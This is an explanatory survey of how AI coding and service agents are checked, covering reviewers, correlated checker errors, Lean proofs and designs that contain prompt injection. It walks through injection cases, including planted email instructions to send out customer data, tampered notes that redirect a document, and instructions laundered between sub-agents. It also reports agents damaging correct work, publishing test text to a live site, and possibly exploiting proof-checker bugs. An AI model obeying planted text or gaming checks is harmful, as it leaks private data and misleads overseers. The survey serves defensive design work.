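Yan reports that Cognition's code reviewer works best when it shares no context with the coding agent, not even the specification. It sees only the changes and looks up anything else it needs. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. Yan suggests that a reviewer that has to work out the purpose of the code will question things the coding agent accepted, including a user's own request for something insecure. The shorter context should also help the model notice details. But Cognition is reporting on its own product,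 and Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares context.

Song's results weakly support this. A fresh reviewer that saw only the work scored 28.6%, compared with 23.8% for one that also saw the original request, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The airline checker did much worse when it couldn't see the conversation. Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from one version of the checker but let it keep the rules. In the 26 tasks where the agent should act, all 104 attempts then failed, compared with a 26% success rate when that version could read the dialogue. Without the dialogue, the checker couldn't tell whether a customer had agreed to anything, so it couldn't separate permitted actions from forbidden ones.

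Kang and colleagues also prove that no amount of reasoning can replace this missing information. Let A be the action the agent wants to take, H the history before it, and p the probability that the action follows the rules, given both. If a checker sees only A and estimates that probability, the smallest average squared error it can achieve is

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with the full history, and the second is the extra error from hiding that history. Suppose half of all identical booking requests come after the customer agrees and half don't, and the dialogue always shows which. Then p is always 0 or 1, so the first term is zero. A checker that can't see the dialogue can do no better than answer "50%" every time, so the second term is 0.25.

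These results are consistent if the context a checker needs depends on the question. To find out whether a program crashes, a checker needs only the program, and the coding agent's reasons can only distract it, but to find out whether a customer gave permission, it needs the conversation. In the payments case from the first section, a checker could find the second charge without any history, but it would need the engineer's messages to know whether the agent had permission to touch the refunds code.

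*Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) recommends turning long records of an agent's work into short summaries that separate what the agent claims from what its tools returned. The summary should also show whether each test belonged to the project or came from a script the agent wrote for itself. A checker could then see that the agent ran the payment tests and they passed, without reading its arguments that the fix is right.

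### Evidence that others can rerun

A verdict of "passed" gives the main agent no way to tell a careful check from a quick glance. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a checker that has to back up its verdict with evidence that others can run again. It divides the work among six roles, each played by a separate call to a model:

1. One role lists the claims that the agent's result depends on.
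2. A second writes down what the work must satisfy. For the final result, it sees the task and some information about the starting files, but not the agent's account, so the agent can't lower the standard by redefining success.
3. A third looks for ways in which those requirements are too weak or too strict.
4. A fourth proposes a way to test each requirement.
5. A fifth runs the test and saves the evidence.
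6. A sixth reviews whether the test really settled the question.

An ordinary program then works out the verdict from fixed rules. A crashed or unavailable test never counts as a pass. If the only evidence is the agent's own record of what it did, the final result stays "unverified". The checker can reject the work only with a conclusive test.

Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose among five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. On the 36 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, it picked a passing attempt 30 times. An older method, in which the same model scores each attempt, did so 24 times. That method gave 77% of the attempts scores between 0.45 and 0.55, so its choices depended on tiny differences.

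Sun and colleagues then attached the checker to an agent while it worked. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with the checker and 63 without it. It solved 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems with the checker and 8 without it, and 45 of 50 computer security tasks with the checker and 37 without it. The agent attempted each task once with the checker and once without. On Terminal-Bench, 16 tasks succeeded only with the checker and 6 only without it. If the checker made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The agent took about ten times as long with the checker, and they didn't test how it would perform without the checker if given the same amount of computation.

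In one case the checker found an error that the official grader had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a table of numbers (a measure of how much the table can stretch a vector) and the vector it stretches. After 4,083 tests, the checker found a two-by-two table for which the program returned a vector that failed the condition stated in the task. The grader had given the program full marks because it tried only one random table of each size. Anyone can confirm the failure by running the program on the saved table.

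This kind of evidence can still mislead. In two of the six tasks where the system picked a failing attempt, it had tested the work against files that the agent had produced. In a database task with this problem, both a standard checker model and a stronger one treated the agent's repaired database as proof that the repair was right.

### False alarms

A checker can also reject good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that models often did this, and that asking them for more than a verdict could make the problem worse. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the work with six newer models on short Python and Java programs. When the models also had to explain each fault and propose a fix, they rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results.

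Many of those rejections turned out to be right. Farrag found that one of the original sets of tests had never run, and that 79 programs labelled correct in a first round of checking had real defects. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also explained and fixed the fault. They accepted only about 1% of faulty programs either way. Models can do much worse on harder material. In a study Farrag cites, twelve current models reviewing computer chip designs rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

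When most work is good, even a low rate of false alarms can make many rejections wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty and the checker explains its rejections. At Farrag's rates, it would reject 9.9 of the 10 faulty programs and 5.3 of the 90 correct ones, so about one rejection in three would be wrong. The explanations are useful when the fault is real, since 93% of the fixes that models proposed for faulty programs passed the tests. But some of their fixes for correct programs broke them.

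An agent that believes every objection can do harm. Farrag cites work by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged correct work in six fields after someone told them it was faulty. Extra checking can also cause damage even when nobody has said the work is faulty. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a harness prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck a working web server. The agent published test text to the live pages, left it there, and failed the grading.

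Stricter instructions make some false alarms more likely. Sun and colleagues' checker rejected a correct video program for using a basic part of Python that wasn't on the task's list of permitted tools. A stronger model didn't help, because it also applied the rule too literally.

### Loops, and who gets the last word

False alarms can also keep an agent working forever, because each objection leads to a change that gives the checker something new to object to. Yan says that Devin and its reviewer often go through several rounds and find new bugs each time, which can take a long while. Most designs therefore limit the number of rounds. Sun and colleagues' harness sends the agent back at most three times. In Zhang and colleagues' basic design, the agent gets one round of objections, and the harness accepts whatever the agent submits next.

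Cognition guards against loops mainly by letting the coding agent overrule the reviewer. The reviewer hasn't seen the user's instructions, so some of its findings will be about things the user asked for or about code outside the task. The coding agent has seen the instructions and can filter out those findings. Yan says this prevents loops, disobedience to the user and unnecessary work, and that current models make reasonable decisions if they have suitable instructions. The reviewer can therefore work without the user's instructions only because the coding agent later checks its findings against them.

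An agent may dismiss a real error that a checker finds, because the agent made the error and reads the objection in the same conversation that contains its reasons for thinking the work was right. Afoud and Wu (2026) therefore argue in *VReAct* that a checker's verdict should be binding. In their design, the agent can't continue past a rejection and has a limited number of attempts. If it runs out, the system gives no answer and states which check failed. In a small pilot with a weak model, two versions without checks answered none of ten questions and ran until they hit a limit. A version with checks answered eight and declined the other two. The pilot used only five different questions, and some of the improvement may have come from other changes that kept the agent from repeating itself.

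A harness can use different rules for different findings. If a checker has a test that fails, the agent can rerun it, and should be able to reject the finding only by showing that the test requires something the task doesn't. It couldn't show that for the second charge in the payments program. Objections about style or scope can remain advice, since the main agent usually knows more about what the user wants. If an action can't be undone, it is safer to let the checker's block stand. PolicyGuard's checker blocked 44% of GPT-5.4's attempts to change something, and on tasks where the agent should act, conversations were about four turns longer than the usual nineteen. If the agent still disagrees after it has supplied what the checker asked for, the harness can ask a person to decide, showing them the proposed action and the rule that the checker thinks it breaks.

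## How much do extra checkers help when they share the same blind spots?

A harness can require several checkers to approve an answer before accepting it. Each extra checker helps only if it catches errors that the earlier ones missed. Checkers that run on the same model, or on models with similar training, may all miss the same errors.

### If checkers made independent mistakes

Let a be a checker's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes as right. If k checkers each have this rate and make their mistakes independently, they all pass the same wrong answer with probability aᵏ. With a = 0.3, five checkers let through 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of wrong answers.

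A user cares more about how likely an accepted answer is to be right. Let p be the share of answers that are right before any checking, and suppose for now that checkers never reject a right answer. Then a share p of all answers is right and gets through, while a share (1 − p)aᵏ is wrong and gets through anyway. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)aᵏ)

If half the answers are right to begin with, one check raises this to 77% and five checks raise it to 99.8%.

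### The errors that are left

Real errors differ in how easy they are to spot. Suppose half of an agent's errors are obvious, and each checker passes only 10% of them, while the other half are subtle, and each checker passes 50%. A checker still passes 30% of errors on average. But five checkers together let through half of 0.1⁵ plus half of 0.5⁵, or about 1.6% of all errors. That is more than six times the 0.24% they would let through if their mistakes were independent. The first checker catches most of the obvious errors, so the later ones mostly face subtle errors, which they are more likely to miss.

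Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. Here a can differ from one wrong answer to the next, and is the chance that a checker of a given kind passes that particular error. Let m be the average of aᵏ over all the wrong answers the agent produces. The chance that an accepted answer is right becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)m)

If a is the same for every error, m equals aᵏ, the earlier formula for independent checks. If a varies between errors, m is larger than that formula predicts whenever there are two or more checks.

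To calculate m, Han has to assume how a varies, and uses a standard family of curves, the beta distributions. Two numbers determine the curve, the average of a and the correlation between two checkers' verdicts on the same wrong answer. A correlation of 0 means one verdict gives no clue to the other, and 1 means the two always match.

In Han's main example, half the answers are right at the start, the average of a is 0.3, and the correlation is also 0.3. For five checks,

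m = 0.300 × 0.510 × 0.623 × 0.694 × 0.742 ≈ 0.049

Each factor is the share of the remaining wrong answers that the next checker passes. The first checker passes 30% of the wrong answers, but the fifth passes 74% of those that reach it. The chance that an accepted answer is right is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.049), or 95.3%, instead of the 99.8% it would be with independent checkers. The table follows 1,000 answers, 500 of them wrong.

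| Checks | Wrong answers left, independent | Wrong answers left, correlated | Accepted answers that are right, independent | Accepted answers that are right, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 77 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 14 | 48 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | Almost none | 9 | 99.999% | 98.2% |

A designer who measured one checker and assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate after five checks by a factor of about 20. Further checks still help in this example, but slowly. Once there are many checks, doubling their number cuts the failure rate to about a third, whereas if the checkers were independent, adding just one check would cut it to slightly less than a third.

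### Errors that no checker catches

Now suppose that checkers of this kind never catch 10% of the agent's errors. However many of them the harness runs, m can't fall below 0.1, so the chance that an accepted answer is right can't rise above

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

These checks can raise the odds that an answer is right by at most a factor of ten. An agent that is right 90% of the time before checking could reach about 99%. To do better, the designer has to improve the agent or find a checker that catches some of the 10% of errors that the current checkers all miss.

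Designers can measure the correlation by collecting some of the agent's known wrong answers and running the checker twice on each. Suppose it passes 30% of them on a single run and 15.3% on both runs. If the runs were independent, it would pass 9% on both. The correlation is (0.153 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer were too few to distinguish errors the checker always passed from errors it passed 97% of the time, but 50 were enough.

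Han stresses that the wrong answers used to test a checker should come from the agent itself. A test with planted errors can make a checker look better than it is, because the checker may catch those easily and still miss the kind this agent tends to make. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. The theory also treats all the checkers as interchangeable, which fits repeated runs of one model better than a mixture of models.

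### When another check makes things worse

Checkers also reject right answers, and this harm can eventually outweigh the benefit of catching errors. In a second example, Han keeps the same false acceptance rates but assumes that each checker passes only 67% of right answers on average. Checkers are more likely to reject some right answers than others, such as correct code in an unusual style.

Of 500 right and 500 wrong answers, about 91 right ones and 25 wrong ones pass five checks, so 78.7% of the accepted answers are right. A sixth checker would pass 76% of the remaining right answers and 78% of the remaining wrong ones. From then on, each check slightly lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. After twenty checks, about five right answers and three wrong ones are left, so the share is only 62%.

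Han suggests that false rejections matter less if the agent can try again, because they then delay the agent instead of lowering accuracy. This seems too optimistic, because if each new attempt is like the last, retrying doesn't make an answer that passes all the checks any more likely to be right.

### How similar are real models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match a third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

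Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A designer who chooses a more accurate checker may therefore get one whose remaining mistakes match the agent's. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

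Two years of progress may have changed these figures, but newer models showed a similar pattern in a test of voting. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

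The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

As the number of models grows, this approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, so a hundred similar models would still be worth fewer than three independent ones.

The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time, and a unanimous vote would almost never have been wrong. Instead, when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases.

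People often disagree about questions like these, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But Kohli got a similar result on a test where models chose the better of two responses and the right choice was fixed in advance. The nine models were worth 1.99 independent votes on that test. Their vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single model was right 95.5% of the time. A designer would need questions with known answers to identify the best model.

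Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. However, all the questions had a few fixed answers, and Kohli notes that the correlation may differ in code review, where a checker has to find the fault itself.

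### Independence or accuracy?

A checker from another company may make different mistakes but also more of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these two effects. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models each accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

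The first term is the share of false claims both models would accept if their mistakes were independent, and the second is the amount correlation adds. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36. Both then accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. If the replacement has the same 0.26 correlation but accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit.

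Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they had 15 open models judge the same claims. They got each model's verdict from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity instead of its text. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a designer can gain much more by testing particular pairs than by just choosing a model from a different company.

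These models, however, judged a fixed set of claims that none of them had written. A model that checks its own answers may be even more likely to miss errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small open models on questions about medical images. Each model checked wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a checker that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

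A different model is therefore worth trying as a checker, especially if the alternative is the model that did the work. The evidence is strongest for small models and images, and it's unclear how much of the effect remains in the large models that run most coding agents.

### Asking a narrower question

Changing the question can also help. When Jin and colleagues had a model answer a question again without seeing its first, wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time, so hiding the answer did little to make the second attempt independent.

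Their remedy, MirageCheck, starts with this second attempt but doesn't count it as a vote. If the two answers differ, the model turns the difference into a narrow question about the image, such as which side of the body an abnormality is on. A fresh copy of the same model looks for that detail without seeing either answer. Another call then decides which answer the observation supports. The false acceptance rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that solved the question again without seeing the first answer. All the steps use the same model, so the improvement comes from asking a narrower question and keeping the observation separate from the answers.

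A designer can also ask a model about both a claim and its opposite. If the model agrees that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is greater than 72, it must be wrong about one of them. When two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and a program can detect this without knowing the right answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this method exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their text answers, depending on the data set. The method can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

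### One reviewer from each company

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) extended the earlier experiment on fresh contexts to reviewers from other companies. In the earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the 30 pieces of work, planted the 150 errors and was the only reviewer. In the new one, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the same material.

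In the main comparison, two fresh reviews by Opus found 64 of the 150 errors between them, or 42.7%. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85, or 56.7%. None of these reviewers saw the original request. The difference of 14 percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 22 points.

Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, but only 35 of these were the same. Still, 65 errors escaped both models, compared with about 54 if their reviews had been independent. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

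The mixed pair may also have done better mainly because GPT-5.4 was a good reviewer. One GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as the two Opus reviews combined. On the 29 pieces of work for which all the reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a team that can run two reviews might do about as well by using the strongest outside model for both.

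The best reviewer also depended on the type of work. On documents, all the outside reviewers had higher F1 scores than the Opus reviews. GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% when it also saw the request, compared with 24.5% for a fresh review by Opus. On code, the fresh Opus review scored highest, with 40.7% to GPT-5.4's 37.2%. The outside reviewers also had blind spots. By a rough keyword count, in about 7% of their false alarms they said that a tool or feature mentioned in the work didn't exist, perhaps because they hadn't learned about it in training.

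### Problems with the data

Several problems make the 14-point difference less certain than its interval suggests. Song had no raw output for the Opus reviews, because another Claude session had copied them into files. Song excluded the doubtful set of self-reviews and 14 failed reviews by outside models, but couldn't verify the remaining Opus records. The Opus reviews in the main comparison came from its best run, which found 56 errors, while the other two runs found 37 and 29. Depending on which runs Song combined, the mixed pair found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and two Opus reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

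A program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. It could credit a reviewer for naming the right line even if the reviewer misunderstood the fault. It also compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, although 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in that run were in English. This may have lowered Opus's score and exaggerated the advantage of the mixed pair.

Opus also planted the errors deliberately, so they may differ from the mistakes it makes by accident. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often a checker misses the agent's natural errors, which is the quantity that matters in Han's formula. When Song repeated the comparison with published data from an older experiment, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the original model, a difference that could also be due to chance.

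### Why a cheap checker can work

In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 20% of the planted errors when it had the original request, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4. A higher share of the errors it reported were planted ones than for any other reviewer, so its main problem was missing errors. Yet in Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' study of coding agents, a checker that cost far less than some of the agents still improved their results.

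One likely explanation is that the cheap checker could run the program it was checking. Seeing from the code alone that a negative balance will break the output takes skill. Running the program with a negative balance and comparing the files takes much less, and the result doesn't depend on the checker's opinion. Song asked the reviewers to find errors by reading, and they couldn't have run two-thirds of the material, which was split evenly between documents and scripts for talks.

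The studies also differed in what they measured, since Song counted how many planted errors each review found, while the coding study measured whether the agent's final work passed the tests. A checker that misses most faults can still help if it finds the one that matters, and the coding agent can ignore some of its false alarms. The cheap checker also had long instructions that listed common faults. No experiment has compared how well a weak model checks the same work when it can and cannot run it, so this explanation is still a guess.

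### Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

Some checks, such as running a program or looking up a flight reservation in a database, get their results from outside the model. They can therefore share fewer blind spots with the agent.

A model usually chooses what to test. If the same model writes a program and its tests, it may fail to account for negative balances in both. The program then passes every test, and ten more tests from the same model might not help. People can reduce this risk by supplying some tests themselves or using a trusted older program to produce the expected results.

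Formal proof checkers go further because they cover every case a statement describes instead of a few examples. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, someone first writes the definitions and the theorem in a precise language. An agent then writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

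In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used this method on the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a finite group, and mathematicians can break any finite group down into simple ones. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long and one of the longest in mathematics. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

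Nobody could read all of that carefully, and a panel of models that did might all make the same mistakes. But the agents don't have to be reliable or independent of one another for the proof to be sound, because the kernel checked every logical step, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The kernel would reject a proof with an error in it even if every agent had missed the error.

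The work also turned up errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong, and the formal proof establishes it a different way. People who check one another's work can evidently share blind spots too.

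### Did the agents prove the right thing?

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement it's given, but not that the statement means what the user intended. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns that a machine-checked proof can still certify the wrong theorem if ordinary mathematics is translated into Lean incorrectly.

In the payments case from the first section, an agent might write the requirement as "no payment number produces more than one charge" and prove that the program meets it. But after a restart, the faulty program created a new number for the same purchase and charged the card again. Each number produced only one charge, so the proof would be correct even though the customer paid twice. The requirement should have been that no purchase produces more than one charge.

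The statement is easier to check when it is short and comes from someone other than the agent. For example, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Stating this in Lean takes only a few lines. As Asher (2026) explains in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, the repository's checks confirm that the code proves the theorem as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and uses only Lean's standard axioms. Without the axiom check, an agent could add the result it needs as an extra assumption.

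Asher also compared parts of the long proof with the research papers behind it. Some intermediate results covered only the special cases the proof needed, and others used different definitions. None of this affects Fermat's Last Theorem, but a mathematician who wanted to reuse one of those results would have to check its exact statement.

For software, the proven statement can also differ from the program that people run, so a protocol can be proven secure while its implementation contains a bug. In *VEIL*, Dalal, Hemo and colleagues used Claude models to write formal proofs about the security of a cryptographic protocol. They warn that nothing formally guarantees that the Lean statements match their paper or any actual implementation, so people have to check this.

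The proof checker can have faults as well. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof. Agents that look for any way to pass a check might find such a bug. The post still presents Lean code as important evidence, but recommends further tests when an AI wrote it. In many cases nobody has yet run those tests systematically, including for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which have some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

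Checking that a statement is the right one still requires judgment. Asher used one agent to compare the Lean code with the papers and a second to challenge the first one's report. The second agent's corrections improved the results, but both agents could still have misread a definition in the same way. Checking the statement is at least a much smaller task than checking the whole proof. An engineer who can't review a long proof about the payments program can still read the requirement at the top and ask what happens if the program restarts.

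## Can splitting work between agents contain malicious instructions?

The errors described so far were accidental, but an attacker can deliberately cause worse ones through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an agent will read. Suppose the shop with the payments program also has an agent that answers customers' emails. Someone sends an ordinary complaint, followed by a paragraph telling the agent to look up other customers' details and send them to an outside address. A human employee would know that a stranger has no authority to order this, but a model might obey.

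The weakness arises because the user's request and the untrusted text reach the model in one stream of tokens, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and ignore them in another. Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The email agent has all three because its job requires them.

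Malicious instructions might be contained by splitting the job between an agent that reads the untrusted text but can't act and another that acts but never reads the text. How well this works depends on what the agents pass to each other.

### One model reads, another acts

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design with two models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

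1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email but doesn't show it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

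A planted instruction can make the quarantined model write a bad summary, but it can't reach the model that has the tools. Willison allows the controller to pass the quarantined model's output to that model only if the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories and the controller confirms that the output is one of them.

The controller also has to restrict what it displays, because an attacker can get a model to put private data into the web address of an image, and displaying the image sends that data to the attacker's server. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo its protection. It also can't protect users who paste an attacker's text into their own requests.

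Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found another gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with them, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model, which never reads the notes, will send the document there. The attacker doesn't need to change the plan, only a value that the plan uses.

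### CaMeL

The same researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, built a system called CaMeL to close this gap. As Willison describes it, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. For Bob's document, the program would fetch the notes, have a quarantined model extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. The privileged model writes the whole program before the system opens the notes.

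An interpreter then runs the program line by line and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Anything the program derives from the notes is tagged as coming from the notes, so the address is still marked as untrusted several steps later. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies rules written in ordinary code. One rule might allow emails to addresses the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any others. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor, adds a way to verify such programs before they run.

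Willison particularly liked that CaMeL doesn't rely on another model to recognise attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks is not good enough for security, because attackers can keep trying until they find one it misses. But someone has to write CaMeL's rules and keep them up to date. If the rules ask the user about too many actions, the user may start approving everything.

### Six ways to limit an agent

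In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model are unlikely to meet this standard reliably, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

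| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate sub-agent reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
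| Dual model | A privileged model handles stored text without reading it | Change the stored text |
| Code, then execute | The agent first writes a program for the whole task, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

Map-reduce is the design closest to a main agent with several searchers. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but its author could have achieved that by writing a fake invoice. The file can't affect the answers about other files or the address the email goes to. If a single agent read all the files in one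 context, one malicious file could redirect the whole job.

Coding agents are harder to protect because they learn a lot from other people's explanations. In the strictest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model turns outside documentation into a formal list of functions, whose names might be limited to 30 characters. The coding agent receives only this list. The conversion probably removes any planted instruction, but it also removes the explanations and examples that a programmer would want.

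### Why an ordinary sub-agent is not a barrier

Restricting a sub-agent's tools limits what it can do itself, but it still sends a free-text report to an agent that can do more. Willison warned in 2023 that a planted instruction could make one model repeat that instruction in its output, passing it to the next model.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) showed malicious instructions spreading between agents in a system with a main agent and two sub-agents. One sub-agent could query a company's database and the other could send emails, but neither could do both. The attacker could add text to the public part of the database but had no access to the private part. When an employee with full access asked a harmless question, the planted text led the database sub-agent to fetch private records and ask in its report for someone to send them on. The main agent then gave that job to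 the email sub-agent.

All but one of the five models that Naik and colleagues tested were vulnerable to at least one version of the attack; the exception was Claude Sonnet 4. All five models are now old. Still, neither sub-agent could have leaked the records alone, and it was the main agent that connected them. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) also found that using several agents raised the risk from planted instructions and reversed some of the safety patterns found in single agents.

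Protecting each agent separately doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected each of three agents with CaMeL and asked the main agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database agent returned the applications along with a planted instruction. Both it and the main agent treated this as untrusted data, so neither changed its plan. But the main agent's program put the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treats any message from the main agent as its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step to email an outsider.

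Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They also prove that it can happen in any system with a main agent and at least one sub-agent, if one of them has a tool that returns untrusted text. If the agent with that tool can call another agent, some user request will lead it to include the text in its instructions to that agent. If it can't, it returns the text to its caller, and some request will lead the caller to include the text in a second call to the same agent. In both cases, an agent receives untrusted text as part of its instructions. The proof assumes only that users can ask for these fairly ordinary sequences of steps. It shows that an attack is possible, but not how often one would work.

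The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call into a message and a set of stored values. For example, the message might be "Send the recipient the provided content", and the stored values would include the summary. The notification agent's privileged model reads the message and can use the summary without seeing it. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the stored values keep their tags when they pass to another agent.

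### Four ways to return a result

The shop's email agent could use any of these methods. Suppose a sub-agent reads each customer's email and returns a result to the main agent, which can issue refunds and send replies.

| What the sub-agent returns | Example | What a malicious email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | A paragraph about the complaint | Give the main agent instructions |
| Fixed fields | Type: refund. Order number: eight digits | Make the sub-agent choose the wrong type or order |
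| A reference to stored text | $complaint-1 | Change text that the system later shows or sends |
| A reference, plus rules in code | The program sends replies only to the address on the order | Change the wording of a reply, but not who receives it |

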